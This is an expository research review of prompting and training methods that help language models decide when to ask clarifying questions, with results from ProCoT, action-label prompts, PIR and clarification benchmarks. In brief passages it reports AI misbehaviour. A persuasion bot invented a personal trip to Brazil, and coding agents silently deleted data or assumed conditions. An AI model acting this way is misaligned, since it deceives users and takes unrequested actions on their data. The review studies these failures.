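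Order still has some effect on newer models. *Order Matters* (2025) measured how much scores varied with the order and choice of examples. The average variation was 0.020 for order and 0.023 for choice, so the two mattered almost equally. Larger models were generally more stable, though GPT-5-nano was especially sensitive to order. *SMMILE* (2025) also reports recency bias in models that answer medical questions that include images.

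*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that reordering twelve examples made no difference on average in the open models it studied, because some parts of the network favour late examples and others cancel that preference. But on half of the individual prompts, a new order changed the odds between labels by a factor of more than 2.7. Testing only one order could therefore give an unusual result even if the model has no order bias on average.

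Zhao and colleagues correct for both biases by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A". They divide the probability of each label by its probability for "N/A" and choose the label with the highest result. If the model rates "N/A" as 61.8% positive instead of a neutral 50%, a text rated 60% positive counts as negative, because 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 is less than 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05. The method doesn't carry over well to clarification, because "N/A" is a very unclear request and asking a question in reply would be sensible, not a sign of bias.

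### Copied requests for help in ProactiveBench

Examples that contain many questions can cause the opposite problem. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that can read images, including GPT-5.2, on whether they ask the user for help when an image doesn't show enough. In one task, blocks hide an object. The model can choose one of four possible objects, say it doesn't know, or ask the user to move the blocks. If it asks, it gets a new image and chooses again. The researchers adapted seven existing datasets and removed images that the models could often identify straight away, which left 7,557 test cases.

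The models identified 79.8% of the objects when given a clear image from the start. When they had to ask for a better view, their average accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower.

In the main test, the models saw only the current image. When the researchers added the earlier images and choices, the average number of requests for help rose from 0.5 to 1.8 per case, but accuracy fell by 7 points. In 12.9% of cases, the models kept asking until they reached the limit. Complete example conversations also led to more requests. On the task with the blocks, one example added 1.4 requests per case and three added 1.6. On a task with objects seen from unhelpful angles, the increases were 0.2 and 0.5. De Min and colleagues call the effects of histories and examples negative biases because they hurt performance. The models tended to repeat requests for help and lose track of the original task.

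A higher rate of requests did not always indicate understanding. When the researchers replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the image was a sketch, one version of the open model LLaVA-NeXT chose requests more often (49%, compared with 37% for the useful ones). It seems to have favored any request over "I do not know", whether or not the request would provide useful information.

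These results support the idea that models copy actions from the prompt, but they don't show how strong the effect is in text conversations. The models chose from a list that included the useful requests, while a text assistant usually has to write its own question. The example conversations also consisted mostly of requests for help, whereas a typical PACIFIC example is mostly answers. Copying PACIFIC's examples would therefore lead to too few questions, and perhaps to repeated questions once a conversation contains several. The researchers had also removed the easy images, so the test provides little evidence about whether models ask unnecessary questions when requests are clear.

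### A test that varies only the share of questions

A tester can measure the effect of balance by changing the share of clarifying questions in the examples and keeping everything else as similar as possible. AmbigSQL suits this test because each clear request has a vague version.

1. Choose 12 pairs of requests on different subjects. For each pair, prepare one example with the clear request and its answer, and another with the vague request and a clarifying question.
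2. Build five prompts with the same subjects in the same order. Use the vague version for 1, 3, 6, 9 or 11 of them.
3. Make two versions of each prompt, one in which the last example is an answer and one in which it is a question.
4. Repeat the process with four more sets of 12 pairs, which gives 50 prompts in total.
5. Run every prompt on the same new requests, half of them vague, and record over-asking and under-asking in the first reply. Include a prompt with the instruction and no examples for comparison.

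The examples stop at the clarifying question so that every prompt contains 12 assistant replies. They don't show the model how to use the user's response, so this test can't measure the final answers.

Under-asking alone could make a prompt look better than it is. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a task where 66% to 95% of the past examples had the same label. It uses balanced accuracy, the plain average of the accuracy on each of the two classes. For clarification, this is

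balanced accuracy = 100% − (over-asking rate + under-asking rate) / 2

Suppose prompts with one clarifying question lead to 5% over-asking and 80% under-asking, and prompts with six lead to 35% over-asking and 50% under-asking. Balanced accuracy is 57.5% for both. With six questions, the model asks more often but is no better at telling which requests need a question. If over-asking stayed at 5% while under-asking fell to 50%, balanced accuracy would rise to 72.5%, which would mean that the extra questions had helped the model recognize ambiguous requests.

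The difference matters most when few requests are ambiguous. If 12% of a service's requests were ambiguous, a model that over-asked on 5% of clear requests and under-asked on 80% of ambiguous ones would take the wrong action 14% of the time. If those rates changed to 35% and 50%, it would take the wrong action 37% of the time.

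## The chain-of-thought format

Chain-of-thought prompts have the model write something about the request before it answers or asks a question. Chen et al. and Deng et al. both use the name, but their examples contain very different amounts of reasoning.

### A verdict or an analysis

Chen and colleagues follow every user message with an instruction to ask a clarifying question if the user's question is ambiguous and otherwise to answer it from the passage and the table. The instruction ends with "Let's think step by step." A line of reasoning comes next, followed by the assistant's reply. In the PACIFIC example they print, the reasoning only states whether the question is ambiguous, without giving any steps.

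Deng and colleagues call their version proactive chain-of-thought, or ProCoT. They give the instruction once, and it requires the model to analyse the question first and then continue with a fixed phrase. For an unclear question, the phrase is "Therefore, the question is ambiguous. The clarifying question is". In their example for Abg-CoQA, a girl called Angie visits a library with her mother, who finds a large red book and later a green one. After hearing that the mother found "the book", the user asks what colour it was. In the analysis, the assistant notes that she found two books and that the user could mean either. It then asks, "Do you mean the first book?"

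The table shows the pension request in both layouts. The analysis in the last column is made up, following the pattern of the library example.

| Part of the prompt | Verdict only (Chen and colleagues) | Analysis first (ProCoT) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | At the top, and again after every user message | At the top |
| Text before the reply | The user's question was ambiguous. | The table shows the effect of a change in the discount rate and of a change in future salary growth. The user doesn't say which rate they mean. Therefore, the question is ambiguous. |
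| Reply | Which rate of increase and decrease are you talking about? | Do you mean the discount rate or future salary growth? |

A language model writes its text in order, so the position of the verdict matters. The verdict-only example uses "is not ambiguous" for a clear question and "was ambiguous" for an unclear one. If a model copies this wording, the fourth word, "is" or "was", determines the verdict, so the model has to work out that two rates fit the request before it writes that word. In ProCoT, both rates are already in the text before the verdict, and the model can reuse them in the question it asks.

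An analysis also helps a developer diagnose the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly calls the pension request clear and gives the figures for the discount rate. The verdict alone doesn't show why the model made this mistake, but an analysis that mentions only the discount rate would suggest that it overlooked salary growth.

Both layouts have drawbacks. Repeating the 32-word instruction for each of the roughly 69 assistant replies in ten PACIFIC conversations adds about 2,200 words to the prompt. ProCoT lengthens every reply with analysis that most users won't want to read, but a program can remove it by deleting everything before the fixed phrases.

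A bare verdict can still be useful. With this layout, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right action on 92.1% of PACIFIC turns, though it reached 91.9% without any verdict. How much a verdict helps probably depends on the model's bias. When Su and Cardie asked models to judge whether questions were clear or ambiguous, without answering them, GPT-4 was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Most of the other models had the opposite bias. If their replies followed their verdicts, GPT-4 would still ask too rarely, and many of the others would start asking too often. Supplying Wikipedia passages mainly made the models more likely to call a question clear and did not generally help them identify ambiguous ones, which is a concern for any assistant that works from documents.

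### ProCoT on ChatGPT and Vicuna

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested ProCoT on ChatGPT and Vicuna 13B. They compared it with the plain prompt and with the version that offers a choice of actions, here called the action list. Each prompt included either one example or none. The models could write at most 128 tokens, including any reasoning.

In the table, F1 measures the decision to ask, and "helpful" is the percentage of replies that human judges found helpful for resolving the ambiguity. The plain prompt has no F1 score because its output doesn't include an action.

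| Model and prompt | Examples | Abg-CoQA F1 | Abg-CoQA helpful | PACIFIC F1 | PACIFIC helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain | 0 or 1 | – | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT, action list | 0 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT, action list | 1 | 20.4 | 23.5 | 17.7 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT, ProCoT | 0 | 23.8 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| ChatGPT, ProCoT | 1 | 27.9 | 45.9 | 27.7 | 35.8 |
| Vicuna, plain | 0 or 1 | – | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
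| Vicuna, action list | 0 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna, action list | 1 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna, ProCoT | 0 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna, ProCoT | 1 | 18.3 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
| Best fine-tuned model | – | 23.6 | 56.0 | 86.9 | 80.1 |
| Always asks (calculated) | – | about 21 | – | 27.8 | – |

With one example, ProCoT nearly doubled ChatGPT's share of helpful replies on Abg-CoQA, from 23.5% to 45.9%, and nearly tripled it on PACIFIC. ChatGPT's decisions about when to ask improved less than the table might suggest. The F1 scores appear to be for CLARIFY alone, since Vicuna's 0.0 would otherwise mean that it took the wrong action on every turn. On that measure, ChatGPT's best PACIFIC result with ProCoT was 28.0, barely above the 27.8 that a model would score by asking a question on all 1,982 turns, of which 320 were ambiguous.

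ChatGPT could have got this score without always asking, for example by asking for clarification on about a quarter of the ambiguous requests and being right to ask 31% of the times it did. Either way, its decisions about when to ask were poor. The model fine-tuned on PACIFIC's training data scored 86.9, so the task was feasible.

On Abg-CoQA, by contrast, ChatGPT with ProCoT scored four points higher on F1 than the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned model barely beat the score calculated for always asking, and Abg-CoQA's labels are unreliable, so this lead is weak evidence of better judgement.

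The example mattered most for the smaller model, Vicuna, which hardly benefited from ProCoT's instruction on Abg-CoQA without one. On PACIFIC, ChatGPT was about equally good at deciding whether to answer or ask with and without an example, but it asked more helpful questions with one.

The human ratings also confirm that word overlap is a poor measure of a question's quality. On PACIFIC, with ProCoT and one example, Vicuna scored 41.3 for word-pair overlap with the reference questions and ChatGPT scored 16.2, but people found ChatGPT's replies helpful slightly more often.

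It is less certain that the written analysis caused the improvement. ProCoT's instruction also includes a rule to ask if the question is ambiguous and answer if it isn't, while the action list only names the two options. A fair test would add that rule to the action list. Deng and colleagues also picked the best of three versions of the written reasoning for each dataset but made no such selection for the other prompts, which may have given ProCoT a small advantage.

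### Four kinds of failed question

Deng and colleagues sorted 100 failures from each dataset by type to find out why ChatGPT's questions still fell short. All the failures were produced with ProCoT and one example. The last column of the table suggests ways a developer could recognise each type in conversation logs.

| Failure | Abg-CoQA | PACIFIC | Likely sign in a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aspect | 21% | 30% | The user replies, but another detail is still missing, and the model guesses it or asks again |
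| Too vague | 16% | 23% | The user repeats the request or asks what the assistant means |
| Already clear | 15% | 5% | The user's reply repeats something from the request |
| No usable question | 48% | 42% | The reasoning calls the request ambiguous, but no question follows |

The paper's examples all come from PACIFIC. When a user asked about the increase or decrease in "the cost", ChatGPT asked which cost. This was the wrong aspect, because the reference question was about the period, though a person reading only the request might also wonder which cost the user meant. When another user asked for the 2019 average of "defined schemes", ChatGPT asked what the phrase meant, which was too vague because the user needed to choose a kind of scheme. A third user asked for the amount of goodwill acquisitions in 2019, and ChatGPT asked whether they meant all goodwill activity or only acquisitions.

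In the largest group, the model recognised the need for clarification but didn't produce a question in the required form. When asked for the average operating income, ChatGPT replied that the document didn't provide it and that the question could not be answered, which was neither of the two actions it was allowed. The 128-token limit could also have cut off some replies before the question.

An action classifier with only two labels would probably count that reply as an answer, so the log would show the model asking too few questions. A developer might then add more examples of ambiguous requests, even though the model had already labeled the request ambiguous. Logging the verdict and the action separately would reveal the mismatch, and a program could have the model try again whenever no question follows an "ambiguous" verdict.

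Without this group, 52% of the 58 remaining failures on PACIFIC, the finance dataset, asked about the wrong aspect, compared with 40% of the 52 on Abg-CoQA. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT lacked the financial knowledge to ask precise questions. The samples give this some support, since questions that were vague or about the wrong aspect made up 53 of the 100 failures on PACIFIC and 37 on Abg-CoQA, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But some of these may have been sensible questions about a detail other than the deleted one.

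*ClarEval* (2026) describes similar failures in AI coding agents. Some ask a generic question, such as whether the user can provide more details. Others silently assume a meaning. For instance, an agent told to "clean up" some data may delete the rows with missing values. Agents also invent conditions, such as "I will assume the data is sorted". These are easier to find than silent assumptions because a developer can search the log for "assume".

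### Reasoning about the type of ambiguity

If vague or misdirected questions come from vague analysis, more specific instructions for the analysis might help. Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025), in *Clarifying Ambiguities*, had a model choose from three types of ambiguity in a search query before it wrote a question:

- Semantic: the words have several meanings, or a name fits several things.
- Specify: the topic is clear but too broad.
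- Generalize: the query is narrower than what the user really wants.

For the query "mirror effect in small room", specifying leads to questions about the placement or shape of mirrors. Generalizing leads to a question about interior design for small rooms, which the user may have had in mind.

The researchers compared four prompts on Llama 3 8B, all with examples. The first only asked for a clarifying question. The second added definitions of the three types, and the third asked for free reasoning about why the query was ambiguous. The fourth combined the definitions with reasoning about which types applied. The table shows how close the model's best question came in meaning to one written by a person, for queries from the ClariQ dataset. For a separate set of web searches, it also shows the quality of the top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a simulated user had answered one question.

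| Prompt | Similarity, all queries | Similarity, most ambiguous queries | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clarification | – | – | 0.123 |
| Question only | 79.3 | 78.5 | 0.232 |
| Type definitions | 78.8 | 79.7 | 0.230 |
| Free reasoning | 80.0 | 78.0 | 0.238 |
| Type definitions and reasoning | 82.0 | 82.4 | 0.244 |

The definitions helped overall only when the model also had to apply them in writing. This is better evidence for written reasoning than the ProCoT test, because two of the prompts contain the same definitions and differ in whether the model reasons about them. Free reasoning had a smaller effect, and on the most ambiguous queries it did slightly worse than no reasoning.

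In the search task, asking any question raised search quality by 0.109. Using the best prompt to improve the question added another 0.012, about a ninth as much.

Every query in Tang and colleagues' test led to a clarifying question, so they did not test when to ask. A prompt that also lets the model answer would need a fourth option for clear requests, because otherwise the model would have to find some ambiguity every time. The ambiguity types should also fit the service. For PACIFIC, "missing year", "missing item" and "missing rate" would probably be more useful than "specify". Choosing a type can also introduce errors. In Su and Cardie's study, models attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope much less often. If a user asks "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", a person might want to know whether the user means the continent, the front or a particular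 battle, but a model with this bias could look for a confusion of names instead.

### Models trained to reason

ChatGPT, Vicuna and Llama 3 8B needed prompting to reason at length. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned in training to write long reasoning before they reply, so "Let's think step by step" may seem redundant for them.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that a step-by-step prompt can bring back visible reasoning after a developer switches off a model's thinking mode. Across six models, this reasoning was most common for open-ended questions and least common for yes-or-no questions. The off switch also worked less reliably on open-ended questions. Clarifying questions are open-ended text, so anyone comparing prompts with and without reasoning should check that the replies meant to have no reasoning contain none.

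More reasoning does not reliably lead to more questions. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave reasoning models problems with a missing premise or goal. The models asked for more information in about 25% of cases, and in about 50% when explicitly told to ask. Their questions usually targeted what was missing, so the researchers suspect that the models notice the gap but fail to act on it. In some failures, the final answer did not match the model's reasoning. In others, the model kept thinking for too long or made up a goal.

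Extra reasoning also did little to help models find ambiguities on *ClarifyCodeBench*, although it made their code more correct. These results suggest that explicitly instructing a reasoning model to ask questions helps more than giving it another instruction to think.

The type of gap also matters. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises. It considers three behaviours, which are asking, giving an answer that depends on a stated condition, and declining to answer. Several models did better when a number was missing than when a qualifier was altered, and none did well on all six kinds of defect. A missing number leaves an obvious gap in a calculation, but a problem with an altered qualifier can still look complete, so the model may never have a reason to stop.

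Long reasoning may be part of the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that training models to reason efficiently makes them better at withholding an answer when a task lacks information. One of its test prompts calls the task very important and asks for detailed reasoning. It also tells the model not to assume what the user wants, and to stop reasoning and ask once it has checked that the question is not well specified. A developer could use the instruction to stop and leave out the request for detailed reasoning.

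Written reasoning also may not determine the action at all. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, such as a search engine. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the model's internal activity with high confidence, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity, the decision changed in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

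Asking the user is a similar choice, and in some systems it is literally a tool call. If the same thing happens there, a ProCoT analysis may sometimes explain a decision the model has already made. The analysis would still be useful for finding ambiguous requests in a log, but it wouldn't be proof of why the model asked.

### Proactive Interactive Reasoning

*Reasoning While Asking* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Learning to Clarify*, uses the term "blind self-thinking" for long reasoning without necessary information. In its example, a user wants the maximum of x − y "given some equation" but doesn't say which. An ordinary reasoning model assumes a condition and writes nearly 2,000 tokens to reach an answer that doesn't fit the user's problem. The paper's model asks for the equation, which is 2(x² + y²) = x + y, and can then find the answer, 1/2, in a few steps.

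Their method, Proactive Interactive Reasoning (PIR), teaches a model to ask in the middle of its reasoning. It changes the model's weights, so it is not a prompt. First, the researchers take reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, split it into steps and measure how uncertain the model was in each step s:

uncertainty(s) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(zᵢ | everything before zᵢ)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the tokens in the step, and p is the probability the model gave to each. The uncertainty is 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. At the most uncertain steps, GPT-4o-mini inserts a question and a user's reply. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 then trains on 4,000 of these conversations. The measure is only a rough guide to where a question belongs, because a model can also be uncertain when the algebra is hard and the user has left nothing out.

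This stage taught the model how to ask but made its answers worse. On a set of maths conversations, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 9.7%. The next stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which the model talks to a simulated user and receives a reward for each result. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer without a question earns a base reward S. After n questions, with a limit of five, a correct answer earns

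S × (1 + (5 − n)/4 × H)

where H is another model's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. One question with a rating of 0.8 brings the reward to 1.8 S. Two such questions bring it to 1.6 S.

After this stage, accuracy on the maths conversations rose to 32.7%, which was 9.8 percentage points above the best competing method's 22.9%. The abstract wrongly gives 32.7% as the size of the improvement. The competing method used a model with no special reasoning training and a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. That prompt raised the model's accuracy by only 1.6 points on maths and 4.2 points on code, and it lowered the score for editing documents.

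*Reasoning While Asking* also tests the choice between answering and asking on Abg-CoQA.

| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Answered when clear | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| PIR | 49.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% |

PIR asked for clarification on about three times as many ambiguous questions as GPT-4o, but it also did so on 29.5% of the clear ones, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. The average that the paper calls accuracy is balanced accuracy. If 11.5% of questions are ambiguous, as in the full dataset, PIR would take the wrong action 32% of the time and GPT-4o 14%. The F1 for CLARIFY would be about 26 for PIR and 21 for GPT-4o. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 27.9 with ProCoT, so PIR's training shows no clear advantage over a good prompt on this task, although the two tests may not have used the same questions.

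The reward may explain why the model asks too often. If the final answer is right, the reward never falls below S, so a needless question carries no penalty. It might also earn a bonus if the rating model rates it highly.

Eight participants compared models on maths problems with missing premises, without knowing which was which, and gave about 500 judgements. They preferred PIR to the original reasoning model 52% of the time and the original 20% of the time. PIR also wrote about a third as much text. The participants belonged to the research group, and because every problem had something missing, the study couldn't measure how annoying needless questions would be. Some participants complained that PIR explained at too much length why information was missing before asking for it. A visible ProCoT analysis could easily have the same fault.

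### Testing whether the analysis helps

The 2025 and 2026 tests show that reasoning models still fail to ask, but they don't directly compare ProCoT with a simpler prompt on such a model. A developer can make that comparison with five versions of one prompt. Every version should tell the model to ask if the request has plausible readings that call for different answers, and otherwise to answer.

1. Thinking mode off, with an immediate reply.
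2. Thinking mode off, with a list of the plausible readings before the reply.
3. Thinking mode on, with an immediate reply.
4. Thinking mode on, with the list before the reply.
5. Thinking mode off, with the reply first and the list after it.

If the list reduces under-asking only when the thinking mode is off, it is unnecessary for a reasoning model. The fifth version is a test of whether writing the list first matters. If it does as well as the second version, the benefit probably comes from the extra instruction rather than the written analysis, and a program can discard the list or save it for the log.

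## The mixed-initiative format

In a chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes about the request before it replies. In the mixed-initiative format, it also writes down an action that it chooses from a list.

### Action labels and action lists

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, introduced the action label, a sentence before each assistant turn that names its action. They used two existing datasets, one in which a supporter comforts someone with a personal problem and one in which a persuader asks someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. The datasets assign one of eight strategies to each supporter turn and one of ten to each persuader turn. The researchers turned each strategy into a plain sentence, such as "The Persuader uses a logical appeal." Their prompt gives some background, then the conversation so far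 with a label before each of these turns, and finally the label for the next turn, so the model writes only the reply.

The list of actions comes from Deng and colleagues' proactive prompting. For unclear requests, they instruct the model to answer or ask, and to begin with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". These openings work much like labels, because once the model has written "The clarifying question is", it will almost certainly write a question next.

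*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined the two ideas as a baseline for a new method. There, ChatGPT first picks a strategy from a list. A program then replaces the strategy's name with a full sentence, and ChatGPT writes the reply in a second step, which roughly doubles the prompt text. Chen and colleagues adopted the combination for *Learning to Clarify*, but their model writes the label and the reply in one step.

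### The combined prompt, line by line

Each example in the PACIFIC version has these parts, in this order:

1. The instruction to answer or ask, which is the same as in the standard format.
2. The company's table and a passage of text.
3. A message from the user.
4. The action label. For an unclear request, it is "The user's last question was ambiguous. The Assistant asks a clarifying question." For a clear one, the label calls the question "unambiguous" and ends with "The Assistant directly answers the question."
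5. The assistant's reply. Parts 3 to 5 repeat for each earlier turn.
6. After the user's last message, the list of actions: "Directly Answer" and "Ask a Clarification Question".
7. A request to "use appropriate actions to generate the response".
8. The last label and reply. The examples include them, but in the new conversation the model has to write them.

The label's first sentence is a verdict on the request, much like the one in the chain-of-thought prompt from the same paper, and neither format includes an analysis. The mixed-initiative format adds the named action and the list, and it drops the 32-word instruction after every user message. Each label has 12 words, so ten average PACIFIC conversations need about 830 words of labels, compared with about 2,200 words of repeated instructions.

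The new conversation has the same layout, so its earlier turns need labels too. In a test, the labels can come from the dataset. In a live service, a program has to save each label the model writes and put it back into the prompt at the next turn. A wrong label then stays in the conversation and may influence later choices. A test with correct labels would not show this effect.

A made-up example about a ferry company shows the format on a smaller scale. The background is that ferries leave for North Island and South Island at 9:00 and 14:00. The crossing takes 40 minutes to North Island and 70 to South Island. A foot passenger pays €12 for either crossing.

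| Request | Action label | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| How much is a ticket for a foot passenger? | The request is clear. The assistant answers it. | €12 |
| How long is the crossing? | The request is ambiguous. The assistant asks a clarifying question. | To North Island or South Island? |
| South Island. | The request is clear. The assistant answers it. | 70 minutes |
| What time will I arrive? | The request is ambiguous. The assistant asks a clarifying question. | Are you taking the 9:00 or the 14:00 ferry? |

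The developer writes the first three labels. After the last request, the prompt lists the two actions, with an instruction to choose an appropriate one. The model should then produce the last label and reply. To get both right, it has to detect that the passenger has already chosen an island but not a departure time.

### Carrying out a given action

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested whether a model can follow a strategy label when it writes a reply. They sampled 100 replies from each dataset and removed the text of each reply, but kept the preceding conversation and the label. InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, wrote a new reply from the labelled prompt, and a model fine-tuned for the task wrote another. Crowd workers then judged whether each new reply matched the prescribed strategy.

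| Source of the reply | Match in emotional support | Match in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted InstructGPT | 88% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned model | 81% | 88% |
| Person in the dataset | 85% | 83% |

The prompted model's lead over the fine-tuned one was statistically significant in emotional support but not in persuasion. Without any training on the task, the prompted model therefore followed strategies at least about as well as the fine-tuned one.

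The human replies matched their own labels only 83 to 85% of the time, which suggests that some labels were wrong or open to dispute. The crowd workers rejected the human reply in 17 comparisons from the emotional-support data, but accepted the prompted reply in 13 of these. Some of InstructGPT's apparent failures may also be errors by the people who labelled or judged the replies.

Asking and answering are probably easier to tell apart than, say, paraphrasing someone's situation and acknowledging their feelings, so labels should be easier to follow in a clarification task. But a reply can match its label and still be unhelpful, as when ChatGPT asked a clarifying question about who "he" was in the story about Santa Claus. Model size may also matter, since the researchers' first trials with a much smaller model, GPT-J 6B, gave far less consistent results.

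One hundred crowd workers also chatted with a persuasion bot, 48 using a version with prompted replies and 52 using one with a fine-tuned reply model. Both versions followed the same planned strategies. Participants rated the prompted bot as more competent (4.21 against 3.81 out of 5) and more convincing (4.29 against 3.77). They also rated it slightly higher for increasing their intention to donate (4.15 against 4.00), but this difference could easily be chance.

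One of these chats shows a danger of following a label too closely. When a user asked whether the charity worked in Brazil, the bot said yes and claimed to have travelled there the year before to volunteer. The strategy for that turn was probably to tell a personal story, and a bot has to make one up. A label that commits the model to answering could also lead it to invent an answer when the background doesn't contain one.

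### Choosing the action

In the 2023 test, the strategy came from outside, so the test didn't measure whether InstructGPT could choose a good one. In the notation used earlier, the researchers supplied the action a, and the model only had to produce

p(r | D, C, a)

In the combined format, the model also has to choose a from the list A, so its task is

p(a | D, C, A) × p(r | D, C, A, a)

A high score on the second factor helps little if the first is low. Suppose a model receives 100 ambiguous requests, labels 40 of them correctly and asks a question in 38 of those 40. It acts on 95% of its correct labels, but if it answers the other 62 requests, it is guessing what the user meant. Acting on every correct label would add only two questions, while labelling every request correctly and acting on 95% of the labels would add 57.

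Chen, Yu and colleagues warn that a mixed-initiative system "cannot consist solely of a generation module powered by prompting." They say it also needs a planner, meaning rules or a model that decide when to take control of the conversation, and that a simple set of rules could be enough. The combined format instead uses the model that writes the replies as the planner.

*Learning to Clarify* uses labels in both ways. To create bad examples for training, Chen and colleagues chose the action themselves and gave Gemini Ultra 1.0 a label with the wrong one. If the right action was to ask, for example, the label made Gemini answer. When they tested the format as a prompt, Gemini Pro 1.5 had to choose the action itself, and it chose much better on PACIFIC than on Abg-CoQA.

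The clearest evidence that choosing is harder comes from Deng, Zhang and colleagues, who still had ChatGPT write the replies but changed how the system chose its strategies. They trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, to pick the next strategy, and a program turned its choice into a sentence for ChatGPT. The three tasks were bargaining over a price, emotional support, and teaching a student to translate a sentence into Italian. The table shows how often each system reached its goal within eight turns.

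| How the system chose its strategy | Bargaining | Emotional support | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit strategy | 38.3% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| ChatGPT chose from a list | 56.4% | 75.4% | 53.1% |
| ChatGPT chose from a list, with a sentence for its choice | 56.9% | 78.5% | 56.6% |
| Trained planner chose, with a sentence for its choice | 61.2% | 84.6% | 84.1% |

Adding sentences to the list made little difference. The gains amount to one more successful conversation in bargaining and four more in each of the other tasks. Replacing ChatGPT's choice with the planner's raised success in tutoring by 27.5 percentage points. ChatGPT could evidently carry out good tutoring strategies, but it was bad at choosing them. It did better with no list, perhaps because the list led it to pick strategies it would not otherwise have used.

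Part of the planner's advantage may come from the test itself. ChatGPT also played the user and judged success, and the planner had been trained with the same simulated user and judge. But a version trained only on human conversations still succeeded in 79.7% of tutoring conversations. The same training didn't help in emotional support, where that version succeeded in only 73.1% of conversations, less than ChatGPT with no explicit strategy.

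*Learning to Clarify* describes the combined format as the strongest prompting method in this earlier paper. That is true of how often the bargaining system reached a deal, but other prompts did better in emotional support and tutoring. None of these three tasks is about clarification. The closest evidence on clarification is ChatGPT's F1 for deciding when to ask, which never exceeded 22 when the prompt included a list of actions but no reasoning.

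Some recent systems separate the choice of whether to ask from the writing of the question. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026), a planner tracks how likely each candidate is to be what the user wants, then decides whether to ask a question or commit to a candidate. If it decides to ask, a language model writes a question about a specific attribute, with options that each rule out some candidates. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also train a separate chooser, whose inputs are the remaining candidates and estimates of how informative each question would be.

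A developer can find out whether the labels or the questions are the problem by running the same ambiguous requests twice. In the first run, the model writes its own labels. In the second, the prompt ends with the correct label, and the model writes only the reply. If the share of useful questions rises from, for example, 40% to 90%, the model can write useful questions but often mislabels the requests. If the share stays near 40%, better labels won't help much, and the prompt probably needs better examples of questions.

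### Wording the labels

A label can contain a verdict and an action, as in *Learning to Clarify*, or just an action. The verdict makes the reason for the action explicit, but the two can contradict each other, as when the verdict is that the request is ambiguous and the action is to answer directly. A program can easily detect these contradictions and have the model try again. A label with only an action is shorter and can't contradict itself, but the log then doesn't show why the model chose that action.

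The list and the labels should use the same words. The PACIFIC prompt lists "Ask a Clarification Question" but uses the label "asks a clarifying question". A capable model will connect the two, but a program that searches for the exact name from the list would miss the label.

The labels used by Chen, Yu and colleagues vary in how much they specify. Their label for a logical appeal leaves the argument open, while their label for a personal question says that the persuader asks whether the other person has children. A specific label gives more control over the reply but suits fewer situations. For clarification, naming the missing detail is a useful compromise, as in "The assistant asks which ferry the passenger is taking." The model then has to identify that detail before it writes the question, which could reduce vague questions without requiring a full analysis.

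*Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) describes a similar feature in a system for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people change their behaviour. Before each reply, the model writes a strategy with the reply's intent, its focus and which piece of information to seek. The model bases this strategy on similar ones retrieved from a pool, which the researchers built from only five conversations.

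Small flaws in wording may not matter much. In their persuasion bot, Chen, Yu and colleagues joined two sentences carelessly, so the label had a capital letter in the middle and named the persuader twice. Participants still rated the bot well. But the researchers didn't compare wordings, and they note that their prompts may not be the best.

### Adding a third action

With only two actions, the model has to guess or interrupt the user, even when neither is ideal. A third action could be to answer under a stated assumption, which the user only needs to reply to if it is wrong. A fourth action, for missing information, would give the model an alternative to inventing an answer. Such an action seemed necessary when ChatGPT was asked for an average operating income and replied that the document didn't provide it.

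Here is how the actions could work for the ferry company, if the passenger writes at noon:

| Action | When to use it | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | There is one plausible reading, or every reading has the same answer | A ticket costs €12. |
| Answer under a stated assumption | One reading is much more likely, and a wrong guess would do little harm | If you take today's 14:00 ferry, you'll arrive at 15:10. |
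| Ask a clarifying question | Several readings are plausible, and a wrong guess could be costly | Should I book the 14:00 ferry today or the 9:00 ferry tomorrow? |
| Say what is missing | The background doesn't contain the answer | I don't have the timetable for public holidays. |

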